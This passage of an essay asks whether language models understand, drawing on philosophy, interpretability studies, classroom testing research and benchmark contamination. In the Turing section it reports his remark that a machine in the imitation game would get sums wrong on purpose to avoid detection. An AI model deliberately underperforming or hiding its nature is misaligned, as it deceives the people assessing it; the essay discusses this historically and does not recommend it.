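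Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that models trained on text can represent things in the world. They start from a theory that what a state represents depends on its function, which in turn depends on a history of selection. A heart has the function of pumping blood because natural selection preserved hearts for doing so. Training also selects, by keeping changes to the weights that improve the output. A state inside a model could therefore acquire the function of tracking the Golden Gate Bridge, and its activation in a passage about the Brooklyn Bridge would then be an error. They hold that a camera or a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for this kind of grounding.

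One might object that the first stage of training selects for predicting text about the bridge, whether or not that text is true. If most of the text said that the bridge was blue, the training would favor "blue". Coelho Mollo and Millière have a stronger case when developers then train the model on human judgments of its answers, because raters, though as fallible as teachers, can mark down false answers.

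Their opponents also have to explain how people refer to things they have never encountered. No student has met Napoleon, but according to one well-known theory, she can still refer to him because she learned his name from people who learned it from others, in a chain that goes back to Napoleon himself. Chen and colleagues report that some philosophers think language models belong to the same chain, since people in it wrote the texts that the models learned from. But the student has seen hats and horses and can use what she knows about them to understand what she reads about Napoleon, while a model trained only on text has only descriptions of hats and horses to draw on.

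Many current models can process images as well as text, which connects them more directly to some of the things they describe. Searle would not have thought this gives them understanding. When critics suggested putting the computer inside a robot with a camera and movable arms, he imagined himself in the robot's head. Some of the Chinese symbols he received would come from the camera, and some of those he handed out would move the arms, but he wouldn't know this and would still be following rules about shapes. He also remarked that anyone who proposes the robot has already conceded that handling symbols isn't enough.

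A critic can accept that models are complex inside and still think that they lack grounding. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that models may learn internal structure, but holds that their training doesn't connect them to meaning the way people are connected to it, through the world and one another. Findings about a model's internal structure therefore bear more on whether it is a collection of tricks than on whether its words are grounded.

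### Concepts, facts and principles

Beckmann and Queloz start from the idea that understanding something means seeing how things are connected. They distinguish three tiers of understanding in language models, based on what a model connects.

*Conceptual understanding* connects the different ways one thing can appear. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, including in phrases like "the colored bridge in SF", descriptions in other languages and photographs. A feature for bridges in general might have done the same, so the researchers also checked that its strongest responses were only to this bridge. They then set the feature's activation to ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, the altered model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge, so the feature also affects what the model writes.

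*State-of-the-world understanding* connects such concepts into facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, and keeps track of changes. A network trained on the board game Othello is an example of such tracking. In Othello, players place discs on a board of 64 squares and turn over the opponent's discs that they trap. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. A probe could read from the network's activations whether each square was empty, black or white, with an error rate of less than 2%. When the researchers altered the activations so that a disc changed color, the network's predictions mostly changed to moves that were legal on the altered board. This suggests the network used its record of the board to choose moves.

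*Principled understanding* connects many facts through one rule. The clearest evidence for it comes from grokking, in which a network may only memorize its training examples for a long time, then suddenly start getting new examples right as well.

Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out what one such network had learned. The network added two numbers between 0 and 112 and gave the remainder after dividing by 113. They trained it on about 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. Clocks use the same kind of addition, where 8 + 7 is 3. On a clock, 8 is a turn of 240 degrees and 7 is a turn of 210 degrees. Together they make 450 degrees, which is one full turn plus 90 degrees, the position of the 3.

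The network did much the same on a circle with 113 positions. It represented each number by the sine and cosine of an angle, and combined them using rules from trigonometry such as

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

It then gave every possible answer c a score:

score = cos(angle of a + angle of b − angle of c)

The score is 1 if c is correct and lower otherwise. With 113 positions, neighboring numbers are only about 3.2 degrees apart, so the number next to the correct one would score 0.998 and be hard to rule out. The network solved this by using several circles with larger steps between neighbors. If each step were 52 times as large, for example, the same wrong answer would score −0.97. Adding up the scores from the different circles gives the correct answer a clearly higher total than the others.

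Early in training, the network resembled LOOK-UP, and by the end it resembled EQUATION. It got the training sums right at both stages, so a test of only those sums wouldn't have detected the change. Researchers could detect it by testing the network on new sums, a test that would also satisfy an ability-based account. By examining the weights, they could explain *why* the network succeeded on sums it had never seen.

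### Streets and orbits

Other networks predict well without having learned the structure we would expect. Keyon Vafa's Manhattan model, for example, gave directions that implied a map with impossible streets. A probe of its activations could usually identify which intersection it had reached, so it tracked its position fairly well. But it lacked a coherent map, and this hurt its performance when the researchers added detours. Vafa reported that closing 1% of the streets reduced its accuracy from nearly 100% to 67%.

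Vafa and another group of colleagues reported a similar result for physics in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a network on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems until it could predict the planets' positions very accurately. Under Newton's law, the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The researchers trained the network a little further to predict these forces, then looked for formulas that matched its predictions. The formulas were nothing like Newton's law, and they differed from one group of solar systems to another.

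The network may still have learned something about orbits. Johannes Kepler accurately described the paths of the planets decades before Newton explained them by a force. Chen and colleagues mention a view, rooted in the philosopher Philip Kitcher's work, that a model that includes Newton's laws is deeper than one that includes only Kepler's, because Kepler's laws can be derived from Newton's. The network might have learned something like Kepler's laws, or only a set of approximations that worked for the orbits in its training data. Its training didn't reward it for finding forces, and it could predict positions without them.

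The result shows that accurate predictions are weak evidence that a network has found the law behind them. If the network had understood orbits through Newton's law, a little training on forces should have been enough for it to apply that law. The law may still have been represented somewhere in the network and the further training failed to use it, but the changing formulas make this less likely.

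### What looking inside can settle

Evidence from inside networks helps to answer Block's objection. His machine lacks intelligence because of how it produces its replies, and researchers can now check how networks produce some of theirs. The network that adds on a circle doesn't look up its answers, and neither does the one that tracks the Othello board. These cases count against the view that networks can only memorize.

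The same evidence doesn't answer Searle, who allowed for any amount of structure in the program. He considered a program that copied every neuron of a Chinese speaker's brain, and imagined a man running it by opening and closing valves in a huge system of water pipes. He thought neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese. Likewise, a man with a table of cosines could carry out the network's method of addition by hand without knowing he was adding. Discovering a more elegant method inside a network won't change the mind of someone who finds this argument convincing. But people who accept the systems reply may take such a discovery as a partial answer to the complaint that its defenders never say where the understanding is.

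Findings of this kind also don't show what else a system can do. Wu discusses the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who took the Othello results as evidence that language models build models of the world and understand it to some extent. Wu accepts that a system with such a model may be able to do untested tasks, provided that those tasks draw on the same model under suitable conditions. But such a system may be like the map user who can't draw a new map. We can't tell from the Othello network's record of the board whether it could work out the rules of an unfamiliar game from a few examples.

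The clearest cases involve small networks, each trained on one task. They do not show how a large language model works out a drug dose or explains why ice floats. To find that out, researchers would have to examine the large model as it does those tasks, and so far they can trace only parts of what happens inside such a model.

### Several mechanisms at once

Researchers who examine large models often find the mixture of rules of thumb and general methods that Beckmann and Queloz describe. A single model may repeat some passages from its training text word for word, complete others from statistics about short phrases, and use something like a general rule for the rest. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, adds 36 and 59 by two parallel routes.

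People also use both memory and calculation. Most adults remember that 7 × 8 is 56 but have to work out 17 × 8, and we don't conclude that they don't understand multiplication. If they forget what 7 × 8 is, they can usually work that out too, and they will notice if their memory and their calculation disagree. A model may not compare the results of its mechanisms in this way. If a shortcut influences the output more than a general method does, the model can get a question wrong even though it has the means to answer it correctly.

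Beckmann and Queloz therefore think we should ask which mechanisms a model uses for a particular task, not whether language models as a class understand. The doctor who has to decide whether to trust a model's diagnosis might get two right answers, only one of which came from a shortcut, and be unable to tell which by reading them. She could learn more by changing a medically relevant detail, such as the patient's age or kidney function, and seeing whether the answer changes as it should.

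## How teachers and researchers test understanding in people

The doctor who changes a patient's age to see whether a model changes its diagnosis is testing the model as good teachers test students. Someone who has only memorized an answer tends to get it wrong when the question changes, so teachers vary the question. They also ask for explanations and look closely at wrong answers.

In 1956 the American psychologist Benjamin Bloom and his colleagues sorted what teachers want students to achieve into six levels: knowledge, comprehension, application, analysis, synthesis and evaluation. A student shows knowledge of the quadratic formula by writing it down, and application by using it to solve an equation she hasn't seen before. She might show analysis by finding the faulty step in someone else's derivation. A revision in 2001 renamed the second level "understand" and kept it below "apply",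 so understanding requires less in this scheme than it does for a philosopher like Hills, who expects people who understand to handle new cases.

The same question can test different levels in different students, depending on what they have already practiced. Deriving the quadratic formula takes reasoning if a student has never seen the derivation, but only memory if she has learned it by heart. A teacher therefore has to know, or guess, what each student has practiced.

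### Rules without reasons

Skemp (1976), in *Relational Understanding and Instrumental Understanding*, distinguished two things that teachers and pupils call understanding. Relational understanding is knowing both what to do and why. Instrumental understanding is having a rule and being able to use it. Skemp had previously called this "rules without reasons" and hadn't counted it as understanding, but he realized that many pupils and teachers used the word to mean this. A pupil who learns that area is length times breadth and gets every exercise right would disagree if told he doesn't understand area.

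The difference shows when a question doesn't quite fit the rule. A student teacher asked a class for the area of a field 20 centimeters by 15 yards, and they answered 300 square centimeters. When he asked why it wasn't 300 square yards, they said that area is always in square centimeters. (Fifteen yards is about 1,372 centimeters, so the area is about 27,400 square centimeters.)

Another boy had learned to multiply decimals by ignoring the decimal points, multiplying the whole numbers, and giving the answer as many decimal places as the two numbers had in total. This works because tenths times tenths are hundredths. He used the same method for division and got 0.08 for 4.8 ÷ 0.6. The right answer is 8, because 48 tenths contain 6 tenths eight times.

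Skemp accepted that rules are often easier to learn, that they let pupils quickly get a page of right answers, and that even mathematicians who know why the rules work often use them. His main complaint was that a pupil who doesn't know the reasons behind the rules needs a new rule for every kind of problem.

Skemp also thought that examiners would find it hard to distinguish the two kinds of understanding. Someone who watched him walk through an unfamiliar town couldn't have told whether he was following a fixed route or building a mental map. Similarly, it is hard to tell from a pupil's written work how the pupil was thinking. Skemp thought that talking with the pupil was almost certainly the best way to find out, but that a teacher with more than 30 pupils might not have time.

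### Benny

*Benny's Conception of Rules and Answers in IPI Mathematics* (Erlwanger, 1973) describes what such a conversation can reveal. Benny was a 12-year-old in an American class that used the Individually Prescribed Instruction (IPI) course. The children worked alone through printed exercises, an aide marked their answers against a key, and a child who scored at least 80% on a test could move on. Benny had used the course since second grade. He was among the fastest in his class, and his teacher considered him one of her best pupils in mathematics.

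Benny wrote 1.2 when Erlwanger asked him to write 2/10 as a decimal. His rule was to add the top and bottom numbers, which gives 12, and then put in a decimal point. By the same rule, 5/10 was 1.5 and 400/400 was 8.00. He knew that 4/11 and 11/4 both came to 1.5 and saw nothing wrong with that. When converting decimals to fractions, he thought .5 could be 3/2, 2/3, 4/1 or 1/4, since each pair adds up to 5.

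To add decimals, Benny added the digits and then counted the decimal places in both numbers, so he got .07 for .3 + .4. Counting places this way works for multiplication, and he correctly got 3.2 for 8 × .4. He could also add fractions with the same denominator. His rules produced enough right answers for him to keep passing tests.

Marking against the key made matters worse. Benny knew that 1/2 and 2/4 are equal, but if the key had 1/2, the aide marked 2/4 wrong. He concluded that his other answers marked wrong were also right and that the key listed different versions of them. If he scored less than 80%, he looked for a pattern in the correct answers and changed his own to match, which he called "a wild goose chase". The aide returned his work directly to him, so his teacher would learn of the problem only if he raised it.

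Erlwanger visited twice a week for eight weeks and spent much of that time on remedial teaching. Five weeks later, Benny could write 29/10 as 2.9 and 8/100 as .08, but he still thought that .3 + .4 was .07. He also thought that 3/10 + 4/10 was .7, and explained that this was different because there were no decimals in the question. Measuring things did more to make him doubt his rule. He was 157.5 centimeters tall and his friend was 145.5, and he knew that their heights added up to 303.0 centimeters, but his rule gave 30.30.

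This study covers only one boy, so we can't use it to estimate how many pupils were like Benny. According to Leatham (2014), it was one of the six case studies in Erlwanger's dissertation. It does show that a child can pass tests for four years with serious misconceptions. It is also a problem for Hills's list of abilities. Benny could explain his answers, draw conclusions from his rules and apply them to new cases, but he failed to understand decimals because the rules were false. Her list therefore has to require correct explanations and conclusions.

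### A truck hits a car

A teacher who knows which misconceptions to look for can find them without interviewing every student. *Force Concept Inventory* (Hestenes, Wells and Swackhamer, 1992) presents a multiple-choice test on force and motion, with about thirty questions that require almost no calculation. Researchers have since given the test to language models.

In one question, students compare the forces that a large truck and a small car exert on each other in a head-on collision. The forces are equal by Newton's third law, though it is tempting to answer that the truck exerts more. The collision affects the car more because acceleration is force divided by mass. If the truck has ten times the car's mass, the car's speed changes ten times as fast as the truck's.

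Hestenes and colleagues think students picture a collision as a struggle in which the stronger side must be pushing harder. They listed 28 mistaken beliefs about motion and matched them to particular wrong answers. Another wrong answer to the truck question is that neither vehicle exerts a force and the car gets smashed because it is in the way. Students who choose this may believe that obstacles don't exert forces.

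According to Hestenes and colleagues, most physics professors first thought the questions were too trivial to be informative, then were shocked by their own students' scores. In regular physics classes at Arizona high schools, 612 students averaged 27% before the course and 48% after it. Their scores were not significantly related to their results on a test of elementary mathematics.

A few well-chosen questions can reveal a lot if students go wrong in predictable ways. Four questions on the test concern Newton's third law, each with five possible answers. Someone who guesses has a one in 625 chance of getting all four right, and someone who consistently thinks the stronger side pushes harder will get them all wrong. If guessing and this belief were the only alternatives to knowing the law, four right answers would be very good evidence of knowing it. AI researchers have a related idea called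 a keystone set, which is a smallest set of questions where anyone who misunderstands the concept would get at least one wrong.

Swackhamer interviewed 20 students about their answers, and they were so predictable that they seemed to be reciting what students had said in earlier interviews. But he also found that students fairly often chose the right answer for a wrong reason. In one question about combining two forces, a student could get the right answer by assuming that the larger force determines the motion. Students with the right concept rarely chose a wrong answer. Hestenes and colleagues therefore advise treating a score below about 80% as an upper limit on what the student understands.

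Hestenes also interviewed 16 new graduate students in physics about the questions they had missed. Three of them didn't understand Newton's third law, though they had presumably known its wording for years. He asked them to draw the forces on each of two vehicles in contact, then on the pair. They realized that if one vehicle pushed harder than the other, the pair would speed up with nothing outside pushing it, and they could then correct their own mistakes.

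### Harvard students and light bulbs

Eric Mazur, who taught introductory physics at Harvard, gave his own students the same kind of test because he doubted they would have trouble with it. One student asked whether to answer according to what he had taught them or according to how they really thought about these things.

Mazur later put two problems about electric circuits on the same examination. One was a standard textbook problem in which students had to calculate currents and voltages. In the other, a battery lights three identical bulbs in a row, and closing a switch gives the current a way around the third bulb. Students had to say what happens to the other two. At first each bulb gets a third of the battery's voltage. When the switch closes, the third bulb goes out and the others get half each. A bulb's power is its voltage squared divided by its resistance, so if the resistance stays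 the same, their power rises by a factor of

(1/2)² / (1/3)² = 2.25

and they get brighter. This takes much less algebra than the standard problem, but many students did worse on it. Some got full marks for the calculation and none for the bulbs.

Mazur gave Hestenes and colleagues the results of 186 students who had taken a regular Harvard course. The students averaged 77% on the Force Concept Inventory and 66% on a companion test of problem-solving, so it would be wrong to conclude that they could calculate but understood nothing. The two tests may not be equally hard, so we also can't conclude that they were better at concepts than at calculation. Mazur's examination shows that an individual student's mark on one kind of problem can be a poor guide to her mark on the other.

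### Comparing ways of teaching

If the inventory measures understanding, teachers can use it to find out which methods help. Hake, in *Interactive-engagement vs traditional methods*, compared 62 introductory physics courses with 6,542 students in all, using the inventory or an earlier version of it. Some classes knew more than others at the start, so he measured how much of the possible improvement each class had made:

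normalized gain = (average after − average before) / (100 − average before)

where the averages are percentages. The regular classes in Arizona, for example, gained (48 − 27) / (100 − 27), or about 0.29. One of Wells's honors classes, in which students discussed experiments instead of listening to lectures, went from 42% to 78%, a gain of 0.62.

The University at Buffalo's *Evidence of Active Learning's Effectiveness* reports Hake's average gains as 0.23 for traditional courses and 0.48 for courses in which students took an active part. A class that started at 40% would finish at about 54% with the first gain and 69% with the second.

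Nobody assigned these courses to a method at random, and teachers who try new methods may be better or keener. Other results make it less likely that this is the whole explanation. At Arizona State University, classes taught conventionally by seven professors finished with nearly identical scores on the inventory or its predecessor. But adopting a new method did not guarantee success. Eighteen Arizona teachers took a six-week workshop on Wells's method and were enthusiastic about it, yet their students' average scores hardly changed the following year. Hestenes and colleagues thought the teachers had concentrated on the computers and laboratory activities and missed what made the method work.

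### Wrong answers in subtraction

In arithmetic, a wrong answer can reveal a pupil's method. In an example from Ben-Zeev, a pupil works out 63 − 29 and gets 46 instead of 34, because the pupil has subtracted the smaller digit from the larger in each column (9 − 3 = 6 and 6 − 2 = 4). This method gives the right answer to 68 − 25, so a test with no borrowing in it would not reveal the mistake.

In the 1970s John Seely Brown and Richard Burton built a computer program to diagnose such errors, which they called bugs. By 1980, their group had used this program and its successor on thousands of pupils' tests and collected 89 bugs. In *Repair Theory*, Brown and VanLehn (1980) say a pupil has a bug only if it accounts for the answers on a whole test, including the exact digits of the wrong ones.

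They explain many bugs as repairs. A pupil who has learned only part of a procedure gets stuck and, unlike a computer program, doesn't simply stop. He invents something that lets him carry on. VanLehn (1983), in *On the Representation of Procedures in Repair Theory*, gives four examples from pupils who can borrow from most digits but not from a zero. All of them would get 345 − 129 right. On 207 − 169, each gets a different wrong answer:

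| What the pupil does when the 7 is too small | 345 − 129 | 207 − 169 |
|---|---|---|
| Borrows correctly across the zero | 216 | 38 |
| Takes the 7 from the 9 | 216 | 42 |
| Writes 0 in the ones column | 216 | 40 |
| Turns the 7 into 17 and leaves the zero alone | 216 | 48 |
| Turns the 7 into 17 and changes the zero to 1 | 216 | 58 |

The pupil who gets 48 for 207 − 169 starts by turning the 7 into 17 and subtracting 9, which leaves 8. He should have borrowed that extra ten, but he can't take one from the 0 in the tens column, so he leaves the 0 as it is. He then has to subtract 6 from 0. He knows how to borrow from the 2, so he turns the 0 into 10 and gets 4. That leaves 1 − 1 in the hundreds column. His answer is ten too large because he never took the ten he added to the ones column from anywhere.

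A teacher who marks all four answers wrong learns that these pupils can't do the problem. If she looks at the digits, she can also see what each pupil did and that they all have trouble with the same step.

Many errors fit this pattern, but far from all. Young and O'Shea (1981), in *Errors in Children's Subtraction*, examined over 1,500 problems done by ten-year-olds. Leaving aside errors in which a child misremembered a fact such as 9 − 4, they could explain about two-thirds. Orey and Burton (1992), in *The Trouble With Error Patterns*, report that diagnostic programs had failed to diagnose about half the children analyzed.

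Some children may be hard to diagnose because they change procedures. Brown and VanLehn expected that a pupil might show one bug on a test and a different bug on another test a couple of days later. In 1980 they had only anecdotal evidence of this, and they had also found pupils who kept the same bug for months. VanLehn later described a third-grader who switched within a single test. The child got four problems right, but the next two required borrowing from a zero. On the first of these, the child crossed out the zero but didn't reduce it, like the pupil who gets 48. On the second, the child took the smaller digit from the larger, like the pupil who gets 42.

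VanLehn's explanation, which *Repair Theory (K. VanLehn)* quotes from his 1990 book, is that the pupil's underlying procedure stays the same but has a gap, which the pupil fills with whatever repair comes to mind. So a pupil who gets 48 on Monday and 42 on Wednesday isn't necessarily guessing. A lesson on Monday's mistake might not help him on Wednesday, because he might no longer make it, but a lesson on borrowing from zero would help on either day.

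### Zippers and toilets

People also misjudge their own understanding. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zippers, flush toilets and locks. The participants then wrote out, step by step, how some of the devices worked, and rated themselves again. Their second ratings were lower. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth.

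The illusion was much weaker, or absent, for other kinds of knowledge, such as the capitals of countries, how to bake cookies, or the plots of films, so people were not simply overrating all their knowledge. People usually notice at once when they can't name a capital, but they may use a toilet every day without realizing that they can't explain how it works until they try.

A person asked how a toilet flushes probably knows that the handle releases water from the tank. Explaining why the bowl then empties instead of filling up is harder. The rush of water fills the bend in the pipe behind the bowl, and as the water runs down the far side, it draws the rest after it until air gets in. Someone who understands this can work out that quickly pouring a bucket of water into the bowl will also flush it. Asking about the bucket would be a good way to check an explanation that the person might have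 memorized.

### What a passing mark takes for granted

Only two of the 16 graduate students Hestenes interviewed showed perfect understanding of the whole inventory. We would still say that the other 14 understood some mechanics. In practice, we say people understand a subject when they understand enough of it for the purpose at hand. Hestenes and colleagues treat a score of about 80% as the point at which a student thinks in Newton's terms, and suggest that students below about 60% don't yet grasp enough to solve problems effectively.

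Tests also overestimate some students' understanding and underestimate others'. Benny passed many tests that he should have failed. One of the two graduate students with a perfect understanding missed several questions on the inventory because of poor English. Teachers accept such errors because they can usually correct them later by giving another test or talking to the student.

Teachers and researchers also rely on assumptions about how people learn. One is that next year's students will make mistakes similar to last year's, so questions written to catch the old mistakes will catch the new ones. Another is that human memory is limited. Skemp argued that reasons take longer to learn than rules but are easier to remember in the long run, because one connected idea replaces many separate rules. If he is right, a student who can answer a wide range of unfamiliar questions is more likely to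 have learned the reasons than to have memorized a rule for each. Anyone who makes the parity argument for language models needs some substitute for these assumptions.

The assumptions can fail for people too. Hestenes and colleagues warn that students can memorize the inventory's answers, and that a high score then means little. They suggest checking whether everyone in a class chose the same wrong answer, since this may mean that someone gave the students the answers and got one wrong.

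## Whether a model that passes a student's test deserves the same verdict

Suppose a student and a language model both get full marks on a physics test, and the teacher says that the student understands Newton's laws. Many people would hesitate to say the same of the model. According to the parity argument, they shouldn't:

1. If a student gives these answers, they justify us in saying that she understands the subject.
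2. The model's answers are at least as good as hers.
3. No difference between the student and the model defeats the inference from the answers to understanding.
4. So the model's answers justify us in saying that it understands the subject.

The conclusion is only that we would be justified in saying the model understands, and a justified verdict can still be wrong. Benny's teacher had good reason to think he understood decimals, but he didn't. The argument also doesn't assume that good answers constitute understanding. Its defenders can treat the answers as evidence and insist only that the same evidence should count equally for the student and the model.

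### Turing's oral examination

Turing gave an early version of this argument in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He described a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to tell which is which. He then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place.

The brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson objected that a machine would equal a brain only if it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it had felt. Turing answered that, taken to the extreme, this means nobody can be sure a machine thinks without being that machine, and nobody can be sure that another person thinks either. Instead of arguing about this forever, he wrote, we usually follow "the polite convention that everyone thinks."

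Turing then pointed out that oral examiners already use something like his game to find out whether a candidate really understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". He imagined examining a machine about a sonnet it had written, whose first line compares someone to a summer's day. The examiner suggests that "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner then proposes "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine says that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day, the machine explains that the phrase means a typical one. Turing doubted that Jefferson would call a machine that could keep this up "an easy contrivance". He thought the phrase fitted a machine that played a recording of someone reading a sonnet.

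The polite convention does little to support the parity argument. We extend it to people before they have answered any questions, so it can't depend on the quality of their answers. The oral examination is more useful, because the examiner bases each question on the previous answer, so a candidate who has only memorized a text will soon run out of replies.

Turing's game is a worse test of understanding than the oral examination, because the machine has to pass for human. In one of his sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764 and, after about 30 seconds, gets 105,621 instead of 105,721. The mistake may be deliberate, since Turing explained later that a machine playing the game would get some sums wrong on purpose to avoid giving itself away. He also considered the objection that a machine might think very differently from us and lose the game for that reason.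 He called this objection very strong, but said it needn't trouble us if some machine can play the game well anyway.

### Cappelen and Dever's defense

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, defend a much more ambitious conclusion, that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent". They start from everyday observations, such as that ChatGPT understands us when we ask for the capital of France and tells us it is Paris. They argue that anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about it, and that anything that knows things also believes them. They add that answering is an action, and that actions are evidence of intentions and goals.

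Cappelen and Dever imagine a man called Adam who asks Claude for the capital of Spain. Adam agrees that Claude answered correctly but denies that it knows the answer. If a person had given him the same answer, he would have concluded that she knew it, and there would be no point in testing students if we couldn't infer knowledge from right answers. Cappelen and Dever call this special pleading unless Adam has a reason to treat Claude differently. They add that he can't explain why Claude keeps getting such questions right, so he has no reason to rely on its next answer.

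However, Adam could say that Claude produces the right word because its training text often mentions that Madrid is the capital of Spain. This explanation also gives him a reason to rely on Claude for well-known capitals and to be more careful about obscure ones.

Cappelen and Dever reply to explanations of this kind by comparing a horse with an imagined mathematician. The horse, Clever Hans, seemed to do arithmetic by stamping his hoof, but he was watching his trainer and stopping when the trainer's posture changed. The mathematician also works from his audience's reactions. He draws a line on the blackboard, sees people's eyes light up, and continues, and in this way he proves lemmas and uses them to prove theorems. Cappelen and Dever think that at some point he is simply a mathematician, even though his audience's reactions explain each step. Predicting text might likewise be a way of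 knowing things. But the mathematician is convincing because he can do much more than the horse, so the comparison supports crediting a model with knowledge only if the model has a similarly wide range of abilities.

Cappelen and Dever also explain why they aren't worried by Searle's room and Block's machine, which show that something could give good answers without understanding. They claim only that good answers are strong evidence of understanding. If we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife, we conclude that he is the murderer, although he might be innocent. They are right that the mere possibility of innocence doesn't overturn the evidence. But if we saw Jones do the same on stage, we would conclude nothing about murder, because innocent actors often stand over bodies with knives. Similarly, how strong the evidence from good answers is depends on how often something without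 understanding would give them.

Cappelen and Dever might answer that we can simply tell. They claim that people are right well over 99% of the time about which things have mental states, and they point out that many people who talk to language models judge that the models believe and say things. But until recently, almost everything that could hold a conversation was a person, so people's past accuracy doesn't show how well they would recognize a conversational system that lacked mental states. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026), which discusses their book, also accepts an earlier claim that people's judgments about chatbots reflect a tendency to treat them as human.

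### What the teacher already knows

Besides the student's answers, the teacher relies on the assumptions that the student learns and forgets much as other people do and that nobody in the class has seen the questions. If she found out that the student had bought a copy of the test the night before, she would no longer say that the same answers showed understanding. So the first premise depends on background knowledge about students, and the parity argument needs similar knowledge about models.

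Cappelen and Dever could reply that we know a lot about models, since people talk to them constantly and researchers have given them more tests than any student could take. This is a good reply, but it means we have to examine the evidence about models before we can accept the argument.

The teacher may also expect things of the student that the test didn't cover, such as being able to learn the next chapter. Wu, who compared map users with mapmakers, gives a second example, in which even a perfect score doesn't show whether a system can do this. Two imaginary systems sort devices that may or may not have a trigger, a gate, a shield and a charge. Both use the rule that a device belongs to a certain category if it has a trigger and a charge, and both correctly classify all 16 possible devices. They then see labeled examples of a new category. One works out the new rule, while the other keeps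 using the old one. More questions about the old category couldn't have revealed this difference, because both systems had already classified every possible device.

A student who passes a test usually learned the material in much the same way as she will learn the next chapter, so her teacher has some reason to expect her to learn that too. A language model's weights normally stay fixed after training. The model may still be able to learn from examples in its prompt, but we would need to test that separately.

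One way to avoid claiming too much is to give a narrower verdict. *Six misconceptions about large language models* recommends asking which tasks a system can reliably perform, and not treating fluent writing as a sign of beliefs or desires. The claim that a model or a student understands the forces in a collision is easier to support than the claim that either understands physics.

### How good the answers are

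It is now hard to deny that the best models answer questions on most school subjects as well as a good student does. Developers also report results on much harder tests. In *GPT-6 Astra*, its September 2026 announcement of the model, OpenAI reports a score of 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of a benchmark of advanced mathematics. The Next Web (2026) gives the figure as 97.6%, compared with 83.0% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

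OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of abstract reasoning. The previous model scored 7.8%, according to The Next Web. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the model scored 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing which information stays available to the model. It scored 62.7% with the standard software that the Foundation uses to compare models from different companies.

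Chen and colleagues recommend stating which system a claim is about. They distinguish a trained model from the same model with tools or other resources, and compare this to asking whether graduates understand logic with or without a pencil and paper. A student who does well with her notes may still understand the subject, but we wouldn't compare her mark directly with the mark of a student who had no notes. The 99.9% is likewise a result for the model and the additional software together.

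High scores can also be misleading because of contamination, which means that a model's training data included a test's questions or answers. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes this problem in a widely used programming test. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the test asks models to write code that fixes 500 problems from real software projects. The projects are public, so a model may have seen the fixes during training. OpenAI compares this to giving students the questions and answers before an exam.

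OpenAI's audit also found the opposite error, in which the test rejects programs that work. The audit examined 138 problems that models often failed to solve, which make up 27.6% of the test. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82, had faulty checks that caused this error. So a programmer who solved every problem correctly could still lose marks on about 16% of the test.

The two problems make the scores hard to interpret. A faulty check might accept only programs that share some detail with the original fix, such as a function name that isn't in the question. Passing such a check may be better evidence that a model has seen the fix than that it can program. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but later audited that test too and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken.

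A model's score may be higher or lower than its answers deserve, so we sometimes have to look at the answers themselves. None of this shows that models can't program.

### The same pass and two conclusions

A calculation with invented figures shows how much contamination and shortcuts can matter. Suppose 200 students take a test, and half of them understand the subject. Those who understand it each have a 90% chance of passing, and the others each have a 5% chance. Now suppose 200 models take the same test. Half of them also understand the subject and each have a 90% chance of passing, but the others each have a 60% chance, because they may have seen similar questions or found a shortcut.

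| | Students | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Understand and pass | 90 | 90 |
| Don't understand and pass | 5 | 60 |
| All who pass | 95 | 150 |
| Share of those who pass that understand | 95% | 60% |

Before a test, we should be 50% confident that a student understands the subject and 50% confident that a model does. If all we then learn is that both passed, we should be about 95% confident about the student but only 60% confident about the model, even if they gave exactly the same answers.

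We can do the same calculation with odds. A pass multiplies the odds that the test-taker understands by

chance of passing with understanding / chance of passing without it

The ratio is 0.9 / 0.05 = 18 for the student and 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5 for the model. The 60% could be far too high or too low for any particular test, and treating understanding as all or nothing is a simplification. But someone can use this reasoning to deny the model the same verdict as the student without being prejudiced against machines.

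People also disagree about models before they see any test results. Suppose a skeptic starts out 10% confident that a model understands the subject, and an enthusiast starts out 90% confident. The model then passes a test that it would have a 90% chance of passing with understanding and a 60% chance of passing without it. The skeptic should move to 14% and the enthusiast to 93%, so they will still disagree. If the chance of passing without understanding were only 5%, the skeptic should move to 67% and the enthusiast to 99%. Better tests can therefore bring people closer to agreement, unless one of them is certain from the start. Someone who thinks that no program could possibly understand anything starts at 0% and would stay there after any test result.

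### Making a pass mean more

The obvious way to lower the model's 60% is to write new questions after its training ends and keep them private. The model then can't have memorized the answers to those exact questions, but it can still use shortcuts that work on new questions of a familiar kind.

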